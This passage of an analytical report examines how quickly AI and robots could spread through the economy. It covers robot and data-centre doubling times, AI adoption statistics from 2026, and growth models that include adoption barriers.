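Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar drop that assumption in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. In their account, AI first directs human workers through phones and cameras. They guess this could raise physical output about tenfold. Robots then replace the workers and build more robots, so growth compounds. Much later, microscopic machines might do the building.

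Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the doubling time D would start at about a year. American manufacturing produces value each year equal to about half its physical capital, so if all that output were new capital, the stock would double in about two years. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less. Their second method starts with a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 of work a year, and so pays for itself in five months. Having to build new factories rather than rent existing ones lengthens the doubling time to one or two years, and cheap AI labour in design and management brings it back to about one.

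D, the time it takes the number of robots to double, would also shrink as manufacturers gained experience. Davidson and Hadshar think the number of robots would double between one and five times for each doubling of its growth rate. If D starts at one year, a thousandfold rise would then take between two and 7.5 years, instead of the ten it would take if D stayed constant.

The obvious weakness of the first method is that a shampoo factory cannot make lathes. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) avoids this by using the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. From the 2017 tables, which cover 402 industries, Binder calculated that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about every year, or in well under two years once construction delays are included. People now consume about four fifths of what the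 economy produces, partly because extra factories would have no workers. An economy that can build its own workers can reinvest much more. Even if it reinvested only half of its output, it would double every 20 months.

In Binder's account, growth starts slowly because robots and the machine tools for making them are scarce. Electricity generation takes about four years to double the first time and two years the second.

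The calculation assumes an AI that can do all the cognitive work humans do, including operating machinery. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, objected that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but reveals very little about how likely it is. Input-output tables record how much steel a press needs, but not whether a robot can mend the press when it breaks. In reply to a related worry, Binder says that if humans still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. This is true only if people who lose their jobs can do the jobs that remain. A former cashier might learn to fit pipes in a few months, but not to run a chip factory.

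The speed limit that Forethought suggests for the far future, with robots doubling in days or weeks, is much less well supported. It is based on how fast fruit flies and rats breed. A reader of the LessWrong version of *The Industrial Explosion* asked why evolution should have found the fastest possible rate, since a superintelligence could probably design something better. Robots may also multiply more slowly than these animals, because they would have to build power stations to supply their energy.

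In Asterisk's debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, one sceptical participant expects the move from a working humanoid prototype to 100 million or a billion good, cheap robots to take 10 to 20 years. According to Forethought, the world had made fewer than 100,000 humanoids by 2025, so reaching 100 million means roughly a thousandfold rise. Doing that in 10 to 20 years requires a doubling time (D) of one to two years, and reaching a billion requires an even shorter one. The sceptic and the enthusiasts therefore roughly agree about how fast robots would multiply at first. They disagree more about when a good enough prototype will exist and how much D will shrink afterwards.

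### Converting car factories

*AI 2027* cites the Second World War, when American car companies switched to making tanks and aircraft, to explain how robots could spread so fast. Converting a factory avoids the wait for a new building. Denain and Rivière give the example of Ford's plant in Louisville, which switched from petrol to electric vehicles in eight to ten months. A government that thought robots would decide a war could order many such conversions at once.

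A commenter on *Once robots can do physical jobs, how quickly could they become a significant part of the work force?* guessed that wartime urgency could raise production from 10,000 humanoids a year to a billion a year in five years, which would require tenfold growth every year. But by the commenter's own account, combat aircraft production rose about tenfold in the first year or two and then slowed to roughly doubling each year. Two years of tenfold growth followed by three years of doubling would give eight million robots a year, which is within the range that Denain and Rivière consider plausible for the end of 2030.

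The number of car plants is another limit. Denain and Rivière estimate that a factory can make about as many humanoids per square foot as cars. The world makes roughly 90 million motor vehicles a year, so converting every car plant would yield about 80 million humanoids a year. After that one large jump, growth would again depend on building new factories, so conversion would not permanently shorten D.

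Car plants also don't make reducers, and a new parts industry can take longer to build than an assembly line. Even with heavy US government spending during the war, the synthetic rubber industry took four years to build from almost nothing. An AI that designed a robot with fewer precision gears might avoid this shortage. The commenter's analogy also leaves out what people would give up. Wartime governments could stop civilian car production, which would be much less popular in peacetime.

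### Chips and electricity

AI also needs physical resources to run. Every running copy of a model occupies chips, and the chips need power:

number of copies = total computing power ÷ computing power each copy needs

China has plenty of electricity but a shortage of good chips, so it helps show which matters more. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes the country's vast expansion of power generation. But *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) finds that one of China's largest AI data centres has only about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

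Cottier and Bye identified the cooling equipment at Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, from satellite images and calculated how much power the buildings could use. They then used estimates of Huawei's sales to infer which chips were inside. They estimated that the site's computing capacity was equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a common yardstick, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Even the top of that range is about 12% of Colossus 2's capacity.

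The main cause is American export controls, which limit both the quality and the number of Huawei's chips. The 910C, the main chip at Horinger, has about three quarters of the computing power of an H100, while Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 have about two and a half times that of an H100. Huawei is also short of the fast memory that AI chips need, so more power stations would not close the gap between its output and Nvidia's. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

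Suppose one copy of a model needs the equivalent of eight H100s. Horinger could run about 10,000 copies and Colossus 2 about 140,000. Either number would be enough to staff a large research laboratory. Replacing ten million office workers with one copy each would take about 70 sites the size of Colossus 2. A shortage of chips can therefore delay mass unemployment by years without delaying a harm that needs only a few thousand copies inside one company.

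Data centres take time to build. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, workers began clearing land for the data centre in October 2023, and its first building was running by June 2025. Buildings at the site have taken about two years on average from the start of shell construction to roughly full operation, and Epoch AI expects the next one under construction to open in early 2028.

Capacity can double in less than two years even when each site takes two years to build, because companies start larger sites before they finish smaller ones. The computing power of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a thousandfold rise would take just under six years, though each new largest site needs more chips, power and money than the last.

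Connecting a data centre to the electricity grid can take longer than building it, because the utility may have to build power lines and substations first. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical American power plant that opened in 2023 had applied for its grid connection about five years earlier. A data centre that depends on a new plant may have to wait for that plant's connection. Some companies avoid part of the delay by installing gas turbines on site, if they can get the turbines and the permits.

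Because of these lead times, companies largely fix their supply of chips years in advance. Leicht argues in *Homeostatic AI Progress* that rapid progress therefore slows itself down. If a new model is very useful, customer demand for it takes chips away from developing the next one. An AI agent that works for twice as long and attracts twice as much use needs four times the computing power.

Better algorithms loosen this limit. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* attributes about half of AI scaling since 2020 to algorithmic progress, and Forethought estimates that the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles every year or less. At that rate the same chips could run at least twice as many copies of an equally capable model each year. Leicht answers that customers with important work will want the best model, which remains expensive to run. This seems right about customers, but the argument is weaker for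 a company's own research, because a company that expects automated research to be worth more than next quarter's sales can serve fewer customers and use the chips for that research.

### What intelligence and money can shorten

The table places each limit where the evidence so far is strongest, but several could belong elsewhere. For example, a good design can remove the need for a factory, and a rich laboratory can buy a better AI.

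| What can shorten it | Limits |
|---|---|
| Intelligence | Rounds of experiments wasted on poor candidates; the computing power each AI copy needs; robot designs that depend on scarce parts |
| Money | Too few laboratories; slow recruitment of patients; production of gears and chips; construction of factories and data centres; part of the wait for a grid connection |
| Neither so far | Years of follow-up in patients; slow ageing in materials for which no trusted shortcut exists |

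Most of the limits on robots and computing are in the middle row, so they would probably weaken in a war or an arms race. Some delay would remain, because extra money mostly pays for building more factories at once rather than finishing each one sooner. Modelers who use today's doubling time for robots should therefore also test a much shorter one, with a delay of perhaps six months to two years before the first new factories open.

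The limits in the bottom row look the firmest, but they delay only people who wait for test results. A government facing an epidemic can give out a vaccine before anyone knows its five-year effects, and an attacker making a biological weapon has no reason to run safety tests.

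## How fast AI is spreading, and whether slow use shows a barrier or a missing ability

If barriers are limiting the use of AI, people should be using it less than its abilities would allow. The published figures on use in 2026 differ widely, but they could all be right because they count different things. Nearly nine in ten organisations used AI in one survey and about a quarter of firms did in another, while AI assisted only about 6% of American working hours.

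### How many firms use AI

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks 200,000 businesses of all sizes whether they used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share that did at 17 to 20% between December 2025 and May 2026. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* reported in December 2026 that the share had reached about a quarter overall and more than 60% among computing and publishing firms.

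Counting firms gives a corner shop the same weight as Walmart. In a town with nine two-person shops and one factory of 1,000 people, if only the factory uses AI, 10% of firms have adopted it but 98% of workers work for a firm that uses it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that the 18% of firms using AI around the start of 2026 employed 32% of workers. Large firms were still ahead in the Bureau's October data, with 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees using AI, against 23.3% of those with one to four, according to Willison's calculations in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

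The Bureau has also changed its question, which makes long-term growth hard to measure. In September 2025, about 12% of the largest firms said they used AI in "producing goods or services". By February 2026, about 30% said they used it in at least one business function, but much of the increase probably comes from the new wording. Since 19 October 2026, because of an executive order, the Bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI" instead. A note explains that this means AI, but a shop owner who writes invoices with a chatbot might still answer no.

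Other counts are higher, largely because of whom they cover. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, 2026) reports that more than half of the businesses in data from Ramp, which supplies payment cards to businesses, paid for an AI product in September 2026. One cheap subscription is enough to count, and Ramp's customers are probably quicker than most firms to buy new software. The figure of nearly nine in ten comes from the consultancy McKinsey, which surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) notes that 36% of them work for organisations with revenue above $1 billion. At least one person in a company that size is almost certainly using AI.

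There is less evidence from outside the United States. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives at American, British, German and Australian firms. It found that 69% of the firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio and colleagues) estimates that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

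### Why counts of users overstate the change

Counts of workers who use AI have a similar problem, because they group light users with heavy ones. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in August 2026, 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily. The 53% could include both a lawyer who asks a chatbot for a synonym a few times a year and one who drafts every contract with AI. Daily use was 44% in technology, 29% in finance, 24% in professional services, and between 8% and 17% in the other seven industries.

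What people use AI for also matters. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* cites an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors said they used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

Hours of use are a better guide to how much work has changed. Narayanan's contrast between 40% of adults and a few per cent of work hours goes back to Bick, Blandin and Deming, whose *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* puts the share of hours in late 2024 at 1 to 5%, slightly above the range Narayanan quotes. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* has newer figures from the same survey:

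| Measure | Late 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Employed adults who used AI for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Work hours assisted by AI | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Work hours saved by AI | 1.6% | 2.2% |

The three measures fit together:

share of work hours saved = share of workers using AI × share of their hours spent using it × hours saved per hour of use

If users work about as many hours as everyone else, the 2026 figures give 39.2% × 16% × 0.35 ≈ 2.2%, and the late-2024 figures give 28.2% × 14.5% × 0.39 ≈ 1.6%. Nearly all of the growth therefore came from more people using AI and using it for a little longer. The time saved per hour of use fell slightly, from 0.39 to 0.35 hours, although the models had improved enormously. The fall itself means little, because people are poor judges of the time they save and newer users may be less skilled. But if better models alone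 were enough to change how people work, we would expect a rise.

The survey measures how long people spend actively using AI, though, so it misses the work AI does on its own. If an engineer spends ten minutes giving instructions to an AI agent that then works alone for three hours, the survey counts ten minutes. As more people delegate work to agents, hours of active use will increasingly understate how much work AI does.

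AI's effects on whole organisations are still limited. *The state of AI in 2026*, by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), found that 37% of organisations in McKinsey's survey reported any effect on operating profit, no more than the year before. Among employees Gallup surveyed in organisations that have introduced AI, 65% said it had made them more productive, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how their organisation works. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) at the Federal Reserve, concludes that the effects on jobs and productivity so far appear small, and that the recent pickup in American productivity mostly began before generative AI spread.

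Fitting the logistic curve to the rise from 4.1% to 6.3% of work hours gives 15 to 17 years for the main part of the spread, from 10% to 90%, which is much closer to the slow curve of 20 years than to the fast one of four. But the estimate is sensitive to which jobs and months are included. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) gives separate figures for computing and mathematical jobs, where the share rose from 9.2% in late 2024 to 15.1% in the second quarter of 2026. Growth over that whole period implies a spread of about 12 years. But the share had dipped to 9.7% at the end of 2025, and the growth since then implies about four years. Two quarters of survey data on one group of occupations are too noisy to establish which curve AI is following, but they do show how little warning we would have if it moved from the slow curve to the fast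 one.

### The same low figure has two explanations

Barriers could explain why people use AI for so little of their work. So could the simpler possibility that AI can't yet do most of it. In rough terms:

use = share of work AI can do × share of that work which barriers let through

Suppose a firm uses AI for 10% of its work. Its AI might be able to do 50% of the work, with barriers preventing the firm from using it for the other 40%. Or the AI could be able to do only 10%, with no barriers at all. Someone who knows only how much the firm uses AI can't tell which is true.

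The difference matters a great deal for forecasting. Suppose next year's model can do 80% of the work at both firms and the barriers stay the same. AI's share of the work would rise from 10% to 16% at the firm with strong barriers, and from 10% to 80% at the firm without them. Anyone who builds a long adoption lag into a growth or risk model because use is low today would badly underestimate future use at the firm without barriers.

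The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks most of the economy resembles the firm without barriers. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) called the slow-diffusion explanation "cope", an excuse for models that lacked the abilities firms would pay for. He argued that firms should be willing to spend trillions of dollars on an AI that could do the work of knowledge workers, who together earn tens of trillions a year. Firms were spending far less than that at the time.

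Patel thinks the missing ability is most likely learning on the job. A biologist told him that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel answers that it wouldn't be worth building a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task, when an employer can explain such a task to a person once.

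Patel argues that an AI that could learn like this would be easier to bring into a company than a new employee. It could read the company's messages and documents in minutes. Hiring is also risky because employers can't easily tell who is good, whereas a company could run another copy of an AI it already trusted. Patel also quotes the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who asks how skilled, experienced and entrepreneurial immigrants fit into an economy immediately, and says AGI would be able to do the same things.

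### What immigrants have that AI lacks

One reply is that an immigrant arrives as a legal person. She can sign a contract, hold a licence, open a bank account and be taken to court. Her employer can sack her, and she has a reputation to lose. An AI has none of this, so somebody else has to answer for what it does. An immigrant also brings tacit knowledge, which is what people know from experience but rarely write down, such as how to tell when a client's polite email means the deal is off.

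Immigrants can't always start work in their field immediately either. A programmer who moves to the United States can start as soon as she has a visa and a job, but a surgeon often has to repeat years of training before she can operate, however good she is. This delay comes from an institutional barrier, and an AI surgeon would presumably wait longer.

In most office work, accountability looks like a weak barrier to using AI. Companies already answer for the mistakes of their software and junior staff, and they could do the same for an AI that made few enough mistakes. But copies of one model share its faults, so a thousand AI accountants, unlike a thousand human ones, might all misread the same tax rule. Companies therefore have a reason to keep some human checks even on a very good AI.

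The point about tacit knowledge supports Patel's argument. If an AI fails because it doesn't know how a particular office works and can't learn, it lacks an ability. A better model, or one with access to years of the office's emails, might not have this problem. Patel's argument is therefore strongest for unlicensed work that people do at a screen, and much weaker for medicine, law and other fields that legally require a responsible human.

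It also concerns an AI that can do what a skilled person does, which current AI can't. A company that won't reorganise around a tool that does a third of a job might adopt one that does the whole job. So AGI could spread at once, as Byrnes argues, even if today's models face large barriers, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue.

In December 2025, Patel expected such an AI to exist within a decade or two. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He changed his mind because of AI's progress in mathematics and the evidence that it was already speeding up research inside AI companies.

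In Patel's *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), recorded later that month, he still says that current models are less useful at work than their test results suggest because missing learning abilities limit them. He says GPT-6 can solve famous problems in mathematics but "can't be my video editor". He now expects the missing abilities to arrive much sooner, though. If he is also right about diffusion, use should jump when they do.

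### Comparisons that can tell the explanations apart

If two people do the same task and can buy the same models, a missing ability can't easily explain why only one of them uses AI. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 14,000 American workers which of the ten most important tasks in their occupation they performed and which they used AI for. Fewer than 3% of tasks had an adoption rate above 50%, and none exceeded 70%.

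Age, education and sex explained little of the difference between workers. Experience explained more, since people who had used generative AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks. Bick and colleagues suggest that workers make a one-off effort to learn where AI helps, and then apply it more widely. The need for that effort is a barrier that should shrink as more people gain experience. Another possible explanation is that people who like AI both started earlier and use it for more tasks. Two workers who tick the same task may also be doing somewhat different things, since "preparing reports" can mean filling in a form or writing a book.

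Another test is to compare actual use with predictions based on what AI can do. Equitable Growth's summary of the study (2026) reports that 16.8% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants use AI, although the prediction based on their tasks was 61%. They handle sensitive records, and privacy rules may well keep AI out. Among special education teachers, who have more freedom in how they work, 70.9% use AI, about twice the predicted rate. These gaps look like the effect of barriers or their absence, but they may just be prediction errors. Depending on the method, the predictions explain between 5% and 53% of the variation in use across occupations.

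Missing ability is the obvious explanation for other differences. Nobody in the survey used AI to drive a truck or collect a biological specimen from a patient. The most common uses were reading technical documents, preparing research reports and analysing data, all tasks that current models do well.

Tinkoff and colleagues found that 40% of respondents at large organisations were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier, while the share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Small firms can buy the same agents, so the gap is more likely to come from a lack of money, expertise or time to reorganise than from a lack of ability in the models. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports that the 10% of firms using its products most heavily generate 8.3 times as much AI output per user as typical firms. This is weaker evidence of a barrier, because those firms may have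 more of the work that AI does well. Output is also a rough measure of value, since an agent can produce a lot of it by rewriting the same file repeatedly.

The timing of a jump in use can be the clearest evidence of what had been holding it back. Fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used a thinking model on any given day before GPT-5 introduced a switcher that chose the model for them. Use then jumped, which shows that having to choose from a menu had been a barrier. If use instead jumps soon after a more capable model appears, while the product, price and rules stay the same, earlier models probably lacked the ability users needed.

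By this standard, the Census figures suggest that many firms adopt AI on their own schedule. TechInformed reports a US Bureau of Economic Analysis study which found that just over 20% of businesses in late 2025 expected to be using AI six months later, and that just over 21% were. Much better models came out in those months, but adoption did not surge. However, a firm counts as using AI if it used it at all in a two-week period, and most interested firms could have done that with older models. The figures are therefore weak evidence about whether better models would make firms use AI more intensively.

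### Why AI has not replaced software engineers

Software should be the best place to look for missing abilities, because the work is already digital and faces few of the barriers found elsewhere. AI is also unusually good at writing software. If permission is the main limit on how fast capable AI spreads, it should spread first in software.

AI use has spread quickly among computer programmers, with about 80% or more using it at work, according to Equitable Growth. But engineers still have jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, think the evidence is enough to reject the idea that mass layoffs follow once AI's abilities cross some threshold. They argue that if engineers have avoided mass layoffs in a field with so little regulation, most other professions should be even safer.

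They describe knowledge work as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich", in which somebody decides what to build, somebody builds it, and somebody makes sure it reaches its users and works for them. AI speeds up the middle layer. If writing code takes 40% of an engineer's time, an AI that writes it instantly makes her at most about 1.67 times as productive (1/0.6), because she still has to find out what the customer wants and get the program running safely on the customer's computers.

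Whether this reduces the number of jobs depends on demand. If each engineer produces 1.67 times as much, companies need 40% fewer engineers to meet the same demand, but they need just as many if cheaper software leads customers to order 1.67 times as much. The job's history gives some reason to expect demand to grow. DeLong's *Coding Agents as a Continuation of the Normal Technological Development* points out that the United States had 500,000 computer programmers in 1995. By 2025, after 30 years of improvements in tools for writing software, it had 250,000 programmers and 2.25 million software developers, whose work is broader than writing code.

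The evidence on layoffs is weaker than it looks. Willison (2026), summarizing the essay, agrees that the data don't show AI causing mass unemployment. Willison also mentions that in March 2025 New York became the first state to add an AI disclosure box to its layoff notices. But companies fill in these notices themselves, and a company that expects bad publicity has a reason to leave the box unchecked. Companies can also shrink without layoffs by not replacing people who leave.

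The bigger problem is the "won't" in the title. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that better capabilities alone will not automate the outer layers of the sandwich. Some of the work in those layers depends on institutions, such as answering to a customer when a payment system fails. But asking a customer good questions, noticing that she has described the wrong problem and remembering what went wrong last time are abilities, and Patel would say that current AI lacks exactly these. Engineers kept their jobs while AI could do mainly the middle layer, which is good evidence against predictions that coding ability alone would replace them, but much weaker evidence about an AI that could do all three layers.

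Start-ups have no old organisation to redesign, so watching them as models improve is one way to test whether slow use of AI reflects barriers or a missing ability. Yotzov and colleagues already find more AI use at younger firms, which suggests that old habits and systems slow the others down. If start-ups come to build and run large products with a handful of engineers while older competitors still employ thousands, barriers are keeping those thousands employed. If start-ups still need to hire engineers at the usual rate as they grow, even where no customer or law requires a human, AI probably can't yet do the rest of the job.

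## What growth models and forecasters conclude when barriers are included

Economists who forecast AI's effect on growth have to account for both how much work AI can do and how much of it people will let AI do. Some expect growth slightly faster than usual, while a few people in AI companies talk of an economy that doubles every year. Much of the gap comes from different assumptions about what work humans will still do.

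### How the remaining human work limits output

Growth models often treat the economy as a set of tasks. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, scarce tasks limit total output even if other tasks become abundant. For example, free architectural drawings would add few houses if there weren't enough bricklayers.

At σ = 0.5 the standard formula is simple. Call the amount of each task that people do today 1, and let x be the amount that gets done after AI arrives. Then:

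output = 1 / (average of 1/x over all tasks)

Suppose AI makes a share s of the tasks free and unlimited, so that 1/x falls to zero for those tasks. If the workers who used to do them stay put and do nothing else, x is still 1 for every other task. The average is then 1 − s, and:

output = 1/(1 − s)

If those workers all move to the remaining tasks, each remaining task gets 1/(1 − s) times as many people. Its 1/x falls to 1 − s, the average over all tasks falls to (1 − s)², and:

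output = 1/(1 − s)²

The share s is the share of tasks AI can do times the share of those tasks for which people have adopted it. For an AI that can do 80% of all tasks, the results are:

| Adoption | s | Output if workers stay put | Output if they all move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | 1.25 times | 1.56 times |
| 50% | 40% | 1.67 times | 2.78 times |
| 75% | 60% | 2.5 times | 6.25 times |
| 100% | 80% | 5 times | 25 times |

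This simplified illustration leaves out buildings and machines, the cost of running AI, new kinds of work, and the years it takes people to retrain. But it shows why economists who agree about AI's abilities can disagree enormously about growth. With the same AI, output rises by a quarter in one corner of the table and 25-fold in another.

Most of the gain also comes late. If workers stay put, the first 25% of adoption raises output by 25%, while the last 25% doubles it. Output halfway through adoption would therefore be a poor guide to the final gain. Barriers also make improvements in AI harder to see in output. If AI's share of tasks rises from 80% to 90% and workers stay put, output under full adoption doubles from 5 to 10 times today's level, but output at 25% adoption rises only from 1.25 to 1.29 times.

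The results depend heavily on σ. Full adoption would multiply output by only 1.7 or 8.5 if σ were 0.25, but by 625 or more than 3,000 if σ were 0.8. The size of the latter figures is mainly a reason not to take the formula literally at the extremes. Estimates of σ range from below 1 to above 1, and the popular value of 0.5 comes from a study of just three broad groups of occupations.

A rule that covers a whole task can hold back growth for much longer than old habits in particular firms. The formula treats work done without AI as something that AI's work can't easily replace. This is reasonable if a law requires a human surgeon for every operation, but much less so if three quarters of accountancy firms ignore AI while the rest offer the same accounts for almost nothing, because clients would switch.

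Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call the scarce tasks "weak links" and argue that they restrain the growth explosion. In their very preliminary estimates for the United States, the productivity of capital has grown at least five percentage points a year faster than labour and general productivity combined. Automating a task therefore helps mainly by moving it from slowly improving people to a quickly improving machine. This benefit builds up over years, whereas in the illustration the task becomes free at once. They simulate one future in which AI continues the history of American business as a whole, and another based on the computer sector, where automation has been unusually fast.

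### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic's research institute, presents the most detailed recent model that explicitly includes adoption. The model sets σ to 0.5 and describes AI with five inputs: the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects, the share of the work on those tasks that people actually do with AI, the productivity gain where they use it, the share of use that replaces a worker rather than helping one, and the number of new human tasks for each automated one. Korinek and colleagues call the second input "diffusion", though it is closer to intensity of use.

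| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inputs for 2030** | | | |
| Share of tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Diffusion within those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of use that replaces workers | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results for 2030** | | | |
| GDP above the path without AI | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
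| GDP growth over the year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

Without AI, growth would be 2%, unemployment 3.8% and labour's share of income 60%. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios and say that today's data can't rule out any of them. All three start in mid-2026, with AI affecting 14% of tasks and diffusion at 10%. The 10% is a rough judgement, deliberately set below the Census Bureau's figure for the share of firms using AI.

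Diffusion follows a logistic curve, so we can compare the scenarios with the slow and fast curves from the start of the report. The modest scenario implies that diffusion takes about 19 years to go from 10% to 90%, almost the same as the slow curve. It takes about nine years in the substantial scenario and six in the extreme one, which is still slower than the four-year fast curve. "Extreme" therefore describes how much AI can do as well as how fast people adopt it.

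To a first approximation, the gain in the economy's overall productivity is:

0.6 × share of tasks affected × diffusion × gain per use

Here 0.6 is labour's share of income, and the gain is expressed as a natural logarithm, so a 57% improvement counts as 0.45. In the substantial scenario this gives 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 ≈ 3.2%. GDP rises by a larger 8.3% because the economy also accumulates more capital.

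Capability and diffusion affect productivity only through their product, so halving diffusion reduces the productivity gain as much as halving the share of tasks AI can affect. If AI became as capable as in the extreme scenario but diffusion reached only the modest scenario's 20%, the productivity gain would be about 5% instead of 14%, and the economy would look much more like the substantial scenario.

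### Workers who can't easily move

In the illustration, workers either stayed in their occupations or moved at once. Korinek and colleagues model a slow move instead. In their model, AI affects only "cognitive" occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ about 62% of American workers. As AI takes over their tasks, these workers have to find jobs as electricians, carers or builders.

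Three frictions slow them down. First, employers are slow to cut wages in cognitive occupations. Each year, wages close half the gap to the level at which everyone in those occupations would have work, and firms lay people off in the meantime. Second, people are bad at finding jobs in fields they don't know. In normal times, searching outside one's own group of occupations is 17% as effective as searching within it. Korinek and colleagues lower this to 8% in the substantial scenario and 4% in the extreme one, because many people would be searching at once. Third, employers in the growing occupations advertise their vacancies gradually, each month posting openings for between 10% and 50% of the extra workers they want, depending on the scenario.

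The wage friction has surprisingly little effect on GDP but a much larger effect on workers. In the extreme scenario, GDP would be 37% above the path without AI if cognitive wages could fall at once, and 29% above it if they hardly moved. With flexible wages, cognitive workers' pay would be 42% lower than without AI, and 2.6% of them would be unemployed. With rigid wages, their pay would be 3% higher, but 24% would be unemployed.

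The model represents physical barriers by how readily the economy can add capital, such as data centres and machines. Korinek and colleagues assume that the stock of capital rises by 3% for every 1% rise in what owners can charge for its use. If the stock rose by only 1%, GDP in the extreme scenario would be 21% rather than 32% above the path without AI, and average wages would be 9% below that path rather than 10% above it. Slow construction therefore doesn't necessarily protect workers. AI can still take over their tasks, while workers in the remaining jobs have less equipment and owners of scarce capital collect more of the income.

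### Why faster research adds so little

In this model, AI hardly speeds up science, though many people expect that to be the main way it will increase growth. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of useful ideas is only 0.6% larger in 2030 than it would have been without AI.

The main reason is that AI raises the research budget only by raising GDP. Society spends a fixed share of GDP on research, apart from a slow upward trend unrelated to AI. In the extreme scenario, GDP and the research budget are about a third higher in 2030. New ideas also get harder to find as the stock of ideas grows. A lasting budget increase of that size would eventually raise the stock by about 10%, but most of the gain would take decades. Physical tasks also slow research, as they do in real laboratories.

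The model also leaves out AI improving itself, the feedback loop that worries people most. In the model, new ideas make human work more productive but don't make AI better. To account for AI speeding up AI research, a user has to enter a higher gain per use by hand. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a plain-language guide to the model, the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself. Because the model omits this loop, its small research effect is no evidence that self-improvement won't happen. Korinek and colleagues call their estimate a likely lower bound, and more than one outside reviewer told them they may be underestimating how much AI could accelerate technology.

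The reviewers also disagreed about the range. Some thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data.

The model leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which is the main reason it stops in 2030. It also leaves out catastrophic risks, financial crises and political reactions. When people lose their jobs they spend less, which can lead to more job losses. The model doesn't include this effect, so it could make the labour market look too stable.

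Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. The median respondent expected AI to be able to do six of eight listed tasks as well as a professional by 2030, but thought people would use it for only 40% of the work it could do. When the researchers ran these answers through the model, they found that GDP in 2030 would be 8.6% higher than without AI, close to the substantial scenario.

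### Which frictions other models include

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models a longer chain, in which spending on chips and research improves AI, better AI automates more work, and automation leads to growth and more spending on chips. Like the illustration, it has tasks that can't easily replace each other and two extreme settings. In the default setting, displaced workers move smoothly to the remaining tasks. In the other, they never work again. Epoch AI considers the default a relatively aggressive estimate of AI's impact and the other extremely conservative.

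*GATE* also makes rapid construction expensive. If a country has capital K and wants to add I in a year, it pays:

cost = I + a × I²/(2K)

The number a is roughly how many years the country would need to double its capital without serious extra cost. If capital, K, is 100 and a is 1, adding 10 units costs 10.5, a surcharge of 5%, while adding 100 units costs 150, a surcharge of 50%. A similar penalty applies to building up computing power.

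Two optional frictions reduce investment in AI. The first is that companies capture only part of the benefit of their research, so they do less of it than would be best for society. The second is that investors don't know whether automation will stall when AI can do, say, half of all tasks, so they invest cautiously until they find out.

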